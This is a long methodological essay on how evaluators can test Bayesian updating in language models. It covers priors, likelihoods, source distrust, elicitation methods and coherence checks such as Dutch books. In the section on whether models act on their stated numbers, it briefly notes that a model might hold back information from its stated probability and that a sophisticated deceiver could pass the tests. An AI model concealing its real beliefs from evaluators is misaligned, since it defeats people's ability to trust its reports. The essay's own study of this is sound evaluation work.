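The fifth step matters because an evaluator who has already seen the answers can usually find a model that makes them look either right or wrong. Drug regulators have the same worry about clinical trials. In a short summary of its non-binding draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to submit a trial's design, analysis plan and assumptions before the trial begins. Becaris Publishing reports that companies should also simulate how the planned analysis would perform and check whether the data conflict with the assumptions behind the prior. The evaluator would face such a conflict if she found that half of her randomly drawn emails were phishing. She should then change the model openly and mark every system again.

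### Where the likelihoods come from

Likelihoods are least open to dispute when the evaluator designs the process that generates the evidence. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) uses two urns. In one, a share p of the chips is red and the rest are blue, and in the other the shares are reversed. If p is 0.7, drawing a red chip multiplies the odds that the urn is the mostly red one by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. But people rarely ask language models about urns, and a model's training data may contain so many of these puzzles that its answers reveal little about how it handles other evidence.

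Measured error rates, like those of the mammograms, bring the test closer to real questions, but they come with sampling error. If the filter flagged 6 out of 200 harmless emails, the estimated false alarm rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 6.4%. With a detection rate of 60%, the likelihood ratio could then be anything from about 9 to 43. The evaluator also has to assume that her emails resemble the 200 used to test the filter.

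Often nobody has measured the rates, so an expert has to estimate them. Forensic scientists do this when they tell a court how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the prosecution is right than if the defence is. Lund and Iyer (2016), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that no single such number is authoritative. They reworked a published example involving glass fragments and found that assumptions they judged consistent with the data led to different conclusions. According to NIST, the US standards institute where they work, they also argue that Bayesian reasoning works well for a person making her own decision but fails when one person has to pass the result to another.

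*A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, by other forensic scientists, objects that everyone already agrees a court should not accept an expert's ratio without further consideration, so Lund and Iyer are attacking a practice that no one advocates. That may be true of courts, where the other side can question the expert, but it is less true of automated tests, where nobody questions the answer key. An evaluator who relies on expert judgement should therefore ask several experts and keep the spread of their answers.

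The evaluator can also get the likelihoods from the system itself, by asking how probable a flag would be for each kind of email, and then check whether its posterior follows from its own figures. This avoids arguments about the right values and works for questions such as whether a war is coming. But a system with absurd likelihoods can pass, because the check only tests whether its numbers are consistent with each other.

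Sometimes only the direction of the correct update is known. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used pairs of everyday statements for which people had marked whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens a conclusion. Each of the fifteen model configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. Jhang does not claim that these movements were too large or too small, because the data contain no standard for size.

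### When a hypothesis contains a prior of its own

A likelihood ratio is independent of priors only if both hypotheses are simple, meaning that each one fixes the probability of every possible observation. "The coin is fair" is simple, but "the coin is biased" is composite because it covers many possible biases, so its likelihood is an average that depends on a prior over those biases.

Suppose ten tosses give seven heads. A fair coin does this with probability 0.117. What the result says about bias depends on which biased coins the evaluator has in mind:

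| What "biased" means | Probability of 7 heads in 10 | Likelihood ratio, biased against fair | A credence of 50% in "biased" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands heads 70% of the time | 0.267 | 2.28 | 69% |
| Favours heads, with every rate from 50% to 100% equally likely | 0.161 | 1.38 | 58% |
| Lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, equally likely | 0.138 | 1.18 | 54% |
| Every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely | 0.091 | 0.78 | 44% |

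The tosses are evidence of bias in the first row and of fairness in the last. If every rate is equally likely, much of the credence goes to coins that would almost never produce seven heads, so the average probability of seven heads falls below the fair coin's 0.117. A system that lowers its credence in bias after seven heads may therefore have reasoned correctly.

With seven heads in ten tosses, the likelihood ratio for a biased coin over a fair one cannot exceed 2.28, however the evaluator weights the possible biases, because a 70% heads rate makes that result most probable. The ratio can be as low as zero, since a mixed result rules bias out if the only biased coins have two heads or two tails. More data usually settle the direction of the update but not its size. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, the ratio is about 3,700 if the biased coin lands heads 70% of the time and about 430 if every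 rate is equally likely.

Lund and Iyer recommend arranging the possible assumptions in an ordered structure, which they call a lattice, so that readers can see how much the result depends on them. The table is a very small example. An evaluator can reduce this dependence by putting the missing information in the prompt. For example, "the coin is either fair or biased" allows a range of likelihood ratios, but specifying that the biased coin lands heads 70% of the time leaves only one correct ratio.

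### What a doubtful source is worth

A reasonable reader should sometimes use different likelihoods from the ones stated in a prompt, even when those are exact. If a device gives the right reading 95% of the time, a positive reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, and should raise a credence of 50% to 95%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the device is broken and reads positive or negative at random. The probability of a positive reading is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 if it is false. The ratio falls to 0.86/0.14, or 6.1, so 50% should become 86%.

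The answer of 86% is exactly right for someone who has that doubt about the device, though it looks like under-reaction when compared with the nominal figure of 95%. The right answer also depends on how a broken device behaves. It is 80% (a ratio of 4) if a broken device always reads positive, and 94% (a ratio of 15.4) if a broken device reads positive only 5% of the time.

Doubt about the source also puts a ceiling on what it can establish. Arnold and colleagues derive this for a reporter who draws a chip and announces its colour truthfully with probability q. Counting both the true and the false ways in which "red" can come about, the report multiplies the odds on the mostly red urn by

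[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, this is 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, compared with 2.33 for a chip you see yourself. The ratio for a report can't exceed q/(1 − q), which is 4 here, however different the urns are. The doubtful device fits the same formula with q = 0.9, since random readings are right half the time. Even if the device were perfect when working, the ratio for a positive reading would be at most 9.

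Noor and Yang (2026) develop a general theory of such cases in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. They start from axioms that together characterise Bayesian updating on the stated likelihoods. One of them, homogeneity, requires that only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, not how probable the evidence was overall. Noor and Yang drop homogeneity and prove that anyone who satisfies the remaining axioms updates by Bayes' rule on a mixture, with weight τ (tau) on the stated likelihoods and 1 − τ on some alternative account of where the evidence came from. They interpret τ as trust. Their theorem also has a normative reading, on which someone who doubts the stated likelihoods should enlarge her model and keep using Bayes' rule.

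Noor and Yang illustrate why homogeneity fails with a text message asking for money. In a draft of the paper, they suppose that a family member sends such a text with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not, and an acquaintance with probability 0.0002 if in need and 0.0001 if not. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases. But a scammer posing as either would ask for money every time. If there is a 1% chance that the sender is a scammer, the ratio falls only to 1.97 for the family member but to 1.01 for the acquaintance. A credence of 50% that the sender is in need should rise to 66% in the first case and hardly move in the second.

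This lets the evaluator tell distrust from sluggishness. She can write two versions of a question with the same likelihood ratio, one in which the evidence is common and one in which it is rare. According to Noor and Yang, the best-known non-Bayesian updating rules all satisfy homogeneity, so a system following one of them would change its belief by the same amount in both versions. A distrustful Bayesian would generally change its belief by different amounts. The comparison works only if trust and the alternative account stay the same across the two versions, and a strange enough number in a prompt may make the prompt less believable.

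A system's trust in a device should change as evidence comes in. Suppose the system gives a hypothesis 1% and then gets a positive reading from the doubtful device. A working device would rarely read positive when the hypothesis is this unlikely, so the probability that the device is working should drop from 80% to 32%. A second positive reading from the same device should then raise the odds of the hypothesis by a smaller factor than the first. If a broken device stays broken, the two readings together multiply the odds by 14.8. Two positive readings from separate devices, each with its own 20% chance of being broken, multiply them by 6.1 squared, or about 38. The reference model therefore has to specify whether the readings come from the same device or separate ones.

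### How far distrust can excuse an answer

Noor and Yang prove that if the alternative account is pure noise, the posterior always lies between the prior and the posterior that full trust would give. Psychologists call this pattern conservatism, and it appears regularly in experiments on people. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust the information they received. Some apparent failures to update may therefore reflect reasonable doubt about the information.

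An evaluator can also use the same theory to excuse over-reaction. If a source is said to be right 60% of the time but has a 20% chance of being infallible, its reports have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 instead of 1.5. An evaluator who is free to choose any alternative model could excuse almost any update, and Molavi's theorem on misspecified models makes this precise for series of beliefs. Noor and Yang therefore think that anyone who explains an odd update by a different model should give a plausible reason why someone would believe that model.

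An experiment on small language models shows why this requirement is needed. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a predictor with a declared accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the hint should multiply the odds of the option it names by 3r/(1 − r). At an accuracy of 25% the hint carries no information, and below that it counts against the option. Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should move the log odds by 5.89, but it moved them by 1.46 in Qwen 3.5-2B and by 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the hint even when the declared accuracy was zero.

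Distrust might explain this. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the declared accuracy is made up, and thinks that if it is, the predictor is right 60% of the time. As the declared accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, his estimate of the true accuracy rises only from 54.5% to 63.5%. His log odds move by 0.37, close to Gemma's 0.40. He would also follow hints from a predictor with a declared accuracy of zero, because he would estimate its true accuracy at 54%.

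But there is little reason to think that a model should read the prompt in this way. The same two models still moved slightly towards an answer, by about 0.44 in log odds, when the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". They could move away from an option when a hint ruled it out explicitly, so they were not simply unable to lower a probability. The better explanation is that they tend to follow suggestions whatever the source. (Guo and colleagues tested only models with two to four billion parameters, and they leave open whether much larger ones behave similarly.)

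An evaluator can handle a system's distrust of a source in two ways. The prompt can give the source's reliability and tell the system to take that figure as true, which makes doubting it a mistake. Alternatively, the evaluator can ask the system how reliable the source is, then score that estimate separately from how the system uses it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, with separating errors in the estimate from errors in its use. The benchmark attributes altered answers to real news sites that have external reliability scores. Jhang reports that the models tested were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

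Arnold and colleagues show what a test would miss without the separate question. Their reporter told the truth 80% of the time, but the models had to estimate this from a short description. When the prompt did not describe the reporter, the models assigned a reliability of one half, which makes the report worthless, in 13% of sessions. They did so in 17% of sessions for a white elementary-school boy and in 77% for a Black one, often explaining that they had left race and age out of the assessment. A model that assigns a reliability of one half and then ignores the report has applied Bayes' rule correctly. Its error is in the reliability estimate, so an evaluator who checks only the final update will miss it.

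In Jhang's experiment, introducing the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Distrust of the speaker would explain this reduction. But in several configurations, the hearsay wording also led models to move in the wrong direction more often. Simple discounting cannot explain this, because doubt about whether a speaker is merely guessing can shrink an update to zero but can't reverse it.

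### Grading against a range

For the phishing emails, the evaluator accepts priors from 1% to 5% and likelihood ratios from 5 to 20. The acceptable posteriors therefore range from 4.8% (a prior of 1% and a ratio of 5) to 51% (a prior of 5% and a ratio of 20). This range is wide mostly because the priors differ. The acceptable shift in log odds is from 1.6 (ln 5) to 3.0 (ln 20), whatever prior the system starts from.

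She should therefore ask for the credence both before and after the flag, and mark the shift as well as the end point. Four imaginary systems show the difference:

| Credence before the flag | Credence after the flag | Shift in log odds | Posterior within 4.8% to 51%? | Shift within 1.6 to 3.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1% | 40% | 4.2 | Yes | No |
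| 20% | 70% | 2.2 | No | Yes |

The system that stayed at 5% ignored the flag, and the one that went from 1% to 40% treated it as more than three times as strong as the highest estimate. Both would pass a test of the posterior alone. The system that started at 20% updated well from a prior that the company's records don't support. It should score well on updating and poorly on knowledge of phishing, though perhaps that knowledge shouldn't be graded if the prompt never mentioned the records.

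The range of acceptable answers can be too wide if its ends combine priors and likelihood ratios that don't belong together. Suppose the uncertainty comes from the definition of phishing. A strict definition might give a prior of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 20, because the filter is good at catching blatant cases, while a loose one might give a prior of 5% and a ratio of 5. Keeping each prior with its own ratio gives posteriors of 17% and 21%, whereas the range of 4.8% to 51% came from combining each prior with the other definition's ratio.

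### Trying other priors

Sensitivity analysis means repeating a calculation under other reasonable assumptions to see whether the conclusion survives. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for building priors from expert opinion, gives an example from a clinical trial. A prior combining two experts' opinions put the treatment's expected success rate at about 36%. When that prior was varied over a grid, the estimate after the interim data ranged from 33% to 52%, and the probability that the success rate exceeds 30% ranged from 0.71 to 1. *bayprior* concludes that the fine details of the prior do not drive the trial's result. This holds if a probability of 0.7 is enough for the decision, but if the trial needs 0.95, the result depends on which prior on the grid is used.

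An evaluator should check whether changing the prior changes the AI system's mark, not only whether it changes the posterior probability. Comparisons are sometimes stable even when the probabilities are not. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) tries to estimate the probability that various systems are conscious. Its posteriors depended heavily on the prior, but the direction of the update and the ranking of the systems generally did not.

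In one exception, two priors both put the probability that large language models are conscious at 0.5, but the evidence raised it under one and lowered it under the other. The priors had the same average but differed in how tightly they were concentrated around it. An evaluator who knows only that a system started at 50% may therefore know too little about its prior to judge its update.

Gilboa and colleagues make a related point with two coins. You have tossed one 1,000 times and got 500 heads, and you know nothing about the other. A Bayesian will probably give heads 50% for both, and Gilboa and colleagues object that this hides the difference between symmetry based on information and symmetry based on ignorance. A defender of single priors can answer that the difference appears at the next toss. If every bias was equally likely at the start, one more head raises the probability of heads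 to 50.05% for the familiar coin and 67% for the unfamiliar one. This is a good answer, but it depends on having chosen that prior for the unfamiliar coin, and the original complaint was that there is no reason for such a choice.

The theory of imprecise probability avoids the choice by representing a state of belief as a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the standard rule, which is to update every function in the set by Bayes' rule, leaving out any that gave the evidence a probability of zero. The lowest and highest results are the lower and upper envelopes. The envelopes leave out information about the set, as the entry warns, and this happens with the two definitions of phishing. An evaluator can use this method without believing that rational people have imprecise credences, because she only needs a list of the models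 she is willing to accept.

### Whether a wide range passes everything

An obvious objection to a tolerant evaluator is that she will never fail anyone. Suppose she accepts every positive, finite value of Carnap's λ, the number of imaginary observations with which a reasoner starts. If ten parts in a row pass inspection, she has to accept any probability between 50% and 100% that the next part will pass. The range is the same after a thousand passes in a row, because a large enough λ can outweigh them.

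Philosophers call this belief inertia. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that it is a widespread problem for the view that a credal state should include every credence function compatible with the evidence. He also argues that the problem is hard to avoid without giving up the idea that the evidence alone should determine which functions the state includes.

That is a serious difficulty for a theory of rational belief, but an evaluator can escape it more easily because she can exclude priors for practical reasons, as long as she states the reasons. If she admits values of λ from 2 to 10, the acceptable range is 75% to 92% after ten passes and 99.5% to 99.9% after a thousand. The limits of 2 and 10 are partly arbitrary, but anyone who objects to them has to defend a particular prior outside them, such as one that still gives failure a probability of almost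 50% after a thousand passes.

A good reference model can produce a wider range after new evidence. Suppose a witness watches someone toss a fair coin, and all we know about his reliability is that it's between 10% and 90%. Before he speaks, the probability of heads is exactly 50%. If he says "heads", the probability equals his reliability, so it lies between 10% and 90%. The same range results if he says "tails". This effect is called dilation, and critics often cite it as an objection to imprecise probability. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence. The evaluator can keep the range narrow by including the witness's track record in the prompt.

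Before testing the system, she can also try a range on answers she knows to be wrong and see how many it accepts. One common mistake is to ignore the prior and start from even odds. With likelihood ratios from 5 to 20, this gives a phishing probability of 83% to 95%, which the range of 4.8% to 51% excludes. A system that ignores the flag stays at 1% to 5%. The posterior range excludes most of those answers, and the range for the shift excludes all of them. The check is much weaker for the seven heads in ten tosses. If the evaluator admits every meaning of "biased" in the table, the likelihood ratio runs from 0.78 to 2.28. That range includes 1, so a system that ignores the tosses will pass.

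## Eliciting the system's beliefs and checking that they are coherent

The evaluator cannot directly observe a language model's credence before or after the phishing flag, so they have to extract both numbers by some procedure, which researchers call elicitation. Different procedures can give different numbers for the same model and question.

### Five ways to get a number

The most direct procedure is to ask the model for a probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tell the model that it is an expert predictor of future events, give it a yes/no question, and require one decimal number between 0 and 1 in reply. This works on any model, including those that write out their reasoning before they answer. The usual weakness is that the answers are coarse. When Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, collected 960 stated probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an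 open-weight language model, only eight distinct values appeared, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. A model that answers this coarsely can't report a move from 0.93 to 0.96, so a small correct update looks like no update.

Token probabilities give a finer scale. The evaluator asks for a one-word answer, then reads the probabilities of the possible first tokens (words or word fragments). Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.40, "yes" 0.08 and "No" 0.32. The two forms of "yes" total 0.48 and all three tokens total 0.80, so the credence is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. The other 0.20 belongs to tokens such as "The", which could begin either answer. If that remainder is large, the credence reflects only a small part of what the model might have written. Even if it is small, the most likely first token may not match the answer the model would give if it kept writing. Some providers also don't release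 these probabilities.

With repeated sampling, the evaluator asks the system the same yes-or-no question many times and uses the share of yeses to estimate its credence. Fourteen yeses in twenty tries give 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.70 at temperature 1, it has a probability of 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 1 at temperature 0. A more basic problem is that the frequency of an answer can be very different from the credence behind it. A forecaster who is 70% sure of rain may say "yes, it will rain" every time someone asks.

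If the system will write free text for its users, a second model can rate how confident that text sounds. But its rating of "an attack is quite likely" may reflect its own estimate of the chance of an attack, or its own interpretation of "quite likely", rather than the confidence the text expresses. The evaluator can check for this by including texts on invented subjects, for which the second model can have no estimate of its own, and by comparing some of its ratings with people's.

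Economists often prefer to infer what someone believes from her choices rather than her statements. They offer her a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, and see which she takes. Or they pay her by a scoring rule under which she expects to earn the most by reporting honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that a language model can't receive the money, and that it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, told models that such a rule would score their probabilities. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as they did when the ordinary prompt was repeated, while Llama 4 Scout's changed much more.

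The evaluator can also look at the model's decisions that matter within the task, such as whether to diagnose a patient. But a decision depends on preferences as well as beliefs. If missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to diagnose whenever the probability of illness is above 10%. A diagnosis then shows only that the model's credence is above 10%, and the evaluator can infer this only if she knows how the model weighs the two mistakes.

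None of the five procedures is the correct one against which to judge the others. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. Coherent probabilities for the two answers would add up to 1. On average, the token probabilities added up to 0.74 and the stated probabilities to 1.05, so the model looked too reluctant to say yes by the first method and slightly too willing by the second. An evaluator should choose a procedure before the test, use it both before and after presenting the evidence, and ideally repeat the test with a second procedure.

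### One conversation or several

If an evaluator asks for the system's prior, supplies the evidence in the same conversation, and asks again, the second answer is affected by the first answer as well as the evidence. The model might stay near its earlier number, or the repeated question might prompt it to change its answer. To separate these effects from that of the evidence, the evaluator can also present the evidence and the question in a new conversation that doesn't contain the earlier number. If the two posteriors differ, the earlier answer affected the posterior in the first conversation.

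Separate conversations also make sense when one answer could influence another. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities in one conversation and decisions in another, because people who have just stated a belief sometimes act differently afterwards. This problem is hard to avoid with people, but a language model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last. The choice between separate conversations and a single one should also reflect how people will use the system. Different users ask their questions in separate conversations, while an analyst may work through a whole case in one.

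When a conversation is long, an evaluator can copy it after each turn, put the question to the copy, and then discard the copy, so that the main conversation never contains the question. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, with a guessing game in which a model secretly picks one of ten numbers or things and answers yes/no questions about it. In 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with things, GPT-4o named a different target from the one it had named the turn before.

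These models had not written their choice down, and it did not persist. A prior that nobody has asked the system to state may not persist either. An evaluator who wants the system to update from a particular prior should state that prior in the conversation.

### How much of a shift is noise

A system that gives 0.60 one minute and 0.64 the next may not have learned anything in between. The remedy is to ask every question more than once. Suppose the log odds of a system's answers vary between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.3. The shift is a difference between two such answers, so its standard deviation is about 0.42. If the system's average shift after the phishing flag is 2.0, well inside the acceptable range of 1.6 to 3.0, a single trial will still put it outside the range nearly one time in five. With ten repeats before the flag and ten after, this almost never happens. (Noise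 can also make a series of beliefs appear to swing back and forth too much.)

The same approach shows whether an inconsistency is real. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and asked it every question twice. Suppose such a model gives "the label is X" 0.62 and then 0.60, and gives "the label is not X" 0.45 and then 0.46. The two credences add up to 1.07 the first time and 1.06 the second, a difference of 0.01. The difference between two noisy sums varies √2 times as much as either sum, so we divide by √2 and get 0.007. The average of this figure over many pairs is the noise floor, the inconsistency that noise alone would produce in a coherent system.

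The sum of Jev's credences in a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, well above its noise floor of 0.013. If this error had been purely random, averaging the two passes should have reduced it to about 0.045. It fell only to 0.063, so most of the inconsistency was systematic.

Repeating a question word for word doesn't show how much the answer depends on wording. When Li and colleagues described the same event as "not X" and as "Y or Z", Jev's answers differed by 0.060 on average, about five times as much as its answers to identical questions. An evaluator who varies only the random seed will therefore underestimate the noise, so she should include some paraphrases among her repeats.

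Rounding causes larger errors in log odds when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A stated 0.99 could represent anything from 0.985 to 0.995, a range of 1.1 in log odds, which is more than the difference between likelihood ratios of 5 and 14. Questions are easier to mark when both the prior and the posterior are well away from 0 and 1.

### Whether the model acts on the number

A model could report a steady, plausible probability that is unrelated to its other behavior. Yamin and colleagues tested for this with four medical tasks, which covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They used Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. Each model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, the same model chose whether to diagnose the condition,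 rule it out, or defer.

They did not assume that they knew the models' preferences, so they could test fewer things. One is whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill. It diagnoses 40 of them, of whom 45% turn out to be ill, and declines to diagnose the other 60, of whom 20% are ill. The overall rate is 30%, as stated, but the patients it diagnosed were ill more often than the rest, so the model was using information that the stated probability left out.

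All sixteen combinations of model and task failed this test, but often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three models. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the sixteen combinations. Part of it may come from rounding or noise rather than concealment. If a model rounds everything between 25% and 35% to 30%, or if its stated number is a noisy version of whatever drives its decisions, the decision will carry information that the stated probability lacks.

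The other test checks whether decisions move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations. The results for six more were consistent with decisions that never move the wrong way, and only Llama on the fever task clearly failed.

Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are the only ones an outsider can test without assuming anything about the model's preferences. Passing shows that a system behaves like some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief, but not that the system itself holds it. A sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

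### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein think a language model's behaviour is the wrong place to look for its beliefs because it provides little evidence of them. Researchers who have the model's weights can inspect every step of its computation, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses to produce its output. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small separate model that estimates the belief from some of the language model's internal activity, without access to the prompt.

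They set four conditions for calling such a state belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** on subjects that the model can be expected to know about, the state separates true sentences from false ones.
- **Coherence:** its values for related sentences fit together as logic and probability require.
- **Uniformity:** it represents truth in the same way across subjects, so a probe that works on geography also works on medicine.
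- **Use:** the model relies on the state in producing its output.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and none is enough on its own. A probe might detect only whether people often write a sentence, in which case it would look accurate on well-known facts but fail on popular myths. An internal state that tracked what is true in some novel could be perfectly coherent but wrong about the real world.

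Yamin and colleagues present their tests as a way to apply the use condition without examining the model's internals. They also point out that researchers usually train probes on sentences already labelled true or false, so it can be hard to distinguish what the model believes from what the probe learned from the labels. A system's stated numbers may be enough for grading its answers, but an evaluator needs something like the four conditions to claim that those numbers explain what the system does.

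### Four checks on a set of credences

Coherence is the easiest condition to test, because the evaluator needs no reference model and doesn't have to wait for events. Three of the standard checks compare answers to related questions. The failures in the table come from Filbry and colleagues, who asked Gemini 2.5 Pro each question in a separate conversation.

| Check | Requirement | Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers |
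|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The credences in an event and its negation add up to 1 | 35% that China will blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and 88% that it will not |
| Monotonicity | An event is at least as probable as any narrower event that it includes | 60% that Russia will control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 80% that it will control at least 75% |
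| Equivalent descriptions | Two descriptions of one event get the same credence | 3% for at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and 10% for a death toll in "four figures" |

The law of total probability, the fourth check, has more to do with updating because it involves credences that depend on evidence:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

Suppose a system gives an email a 2% chance of being phishing and a 7% chance of being flagged. It puts the chance of phishing at 60% if the email is flagged and 1% if it isn't. Together, the last three numbers imply that the overall chance of phishing is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.01 × 0.93, or about 5.1%, rather than 2%, so at least one of the four numbers must be wrong. If the 2% and the 7% are right, the chance of phishing after a flag can't be higher than 2/7, or about 29%.

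Yamin and colleagues ran this check on their medical cases by withholding one fact about a patient and then asking about each value it might have. The language models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true frequencies. No language model did best throughout, and those that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this check.

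An evaluator can also use a failed check to estimate how precisely she can mark an update. Before seeing the evidence, Gemini gives a 35% probability that Taiwan will be blockaded, but when asked about the absence of a blockade it answers 88%, which implies a 12% probability of a blockade. The two differ by 1.37 in log odds, about as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move a correct system. Using the same wording before and after the evidence removes the problem only if the wording shifts the log odds by the same amount both times. Jev didn't meet this condition, because its inconsistencies were larger where its answers were less certain.

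### Dutch books

Qwen 2.5, the oldest model that Filbry and colleagues tested for coherence, gave a 60% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 50% chance that someone else would. A bettor who treated these credences as fair prices would pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if a Democrat wins and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if anyone else wins. She would spend 1.10 and get back 1 whoever won, so she would be certain to lose 0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the two prices added up to less than 1, her opponent could guarantee her a loss by buying both tickets from her instead.

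Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that credences in a finite set of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. A search for Dutch books therefore covers every violation of the probability axioms. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses a computer to find the most profitable set of bets. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two exclusive events and 0.8167 to the event that one or the other happens. Someone who buys a third of a ticket on each of the two events and sells a third of a ticket on the combination is guaranteed a profit of 0.0111.

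The total stake is limited to 1, because otherwise larger bets could raise the guaranteed profit without limit. The highest guaranteed profit then equals the smallest adjustment that would make the credences coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single credence. In the election example, the profit is 0.05, since lowering the credences of 0.60 and 0.50 by 0.05 each makes them add up to 1.

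The bets are best understood as a way to find and measure inconsistencies. Language models don't bet, and a prudent bettor who noticed her uncertainty would refuse to both buy and sell at the same price, but 60% and 50% are a bad pair of forecasts even if nobody loses money on them.

### The experiment of Filbry, Melo and Gal

Filbry and colleagues took thirty scenarios from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and used ten each for normalisation, monotonicity and equivalent descriptions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, first with each question in its own conversation and then with the related questions in a single conversation.

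For almost every combination of model and check, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book when the answers came from separate conversations. Within a single conversation, the share fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in thirty for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no lasting common representation to draw on when their earlier answers are not in the conversation. They rely on this coherence within a conversation in their later experiments, where a model receives a prior and evidence together and returns a posterior.

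A violation rate of over 50% across conversations does not by itself show a systematic inconsistency, because random variation in the answers could also produce it. Filbry and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7 but counted every deviation as a violation, however small, on the grounds that a bookmaker can multiply the stakes. If a model's answers were coherent on average, but each was independently 0.05 too low, exactly right, or 0.05 too high, with equal probability, its credences in an event and its negation would fail to add up to 1 two times out of three. Some of Gemini's failures, like the 35% and 88% for Taiwan, do seem too large for this explanation.

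A coherent model could also fail a few of the scenarios. In one pair, the questions are whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as chief executive of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still hold the post on 1 January 2027. He could resign, so the two probabilities may properly add up to less than 1. Another pair treats "block" and "strike down" as equivalent in describing court rulings on a set of ballot restrictions, though a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

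The low rates within one conversation may also be weaker evidence of coherence than they seem. A model that can see it just gave a Democrat 50% needs only to subtract that from 1 to make its next answer consistent. Li and colleagues found no such benefit when they sent Jev all ten questions about an item in one request. The sum of its credences in a statement and its negation was still off from 1 by 0.064. This fits the idea that chat models gain from seeing their earlier answers and not just from seeing the related questions together, though the comparison is loose because Jev is a different kind of model.

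### Other audits

Work from 2024 had already reported or predicted incoherence in language models. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr reported that models' forecasts fail checks of negation and monotonicity. Zhu and Griffiths found that models' probability judgments break identities that hold for any probability function, in ways that resemble human errors. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* predicted on theoretical grounds that language models would be open to Dutch books through negated and equivalent sentences.

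Audits from 2026 also measured how incoherent models' answers are. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers about stock returns from fifteen models. In their basic test, they divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all fourteen events that these ranges can form, each in a new session. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a typical set of answers coherent would have required changes of about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

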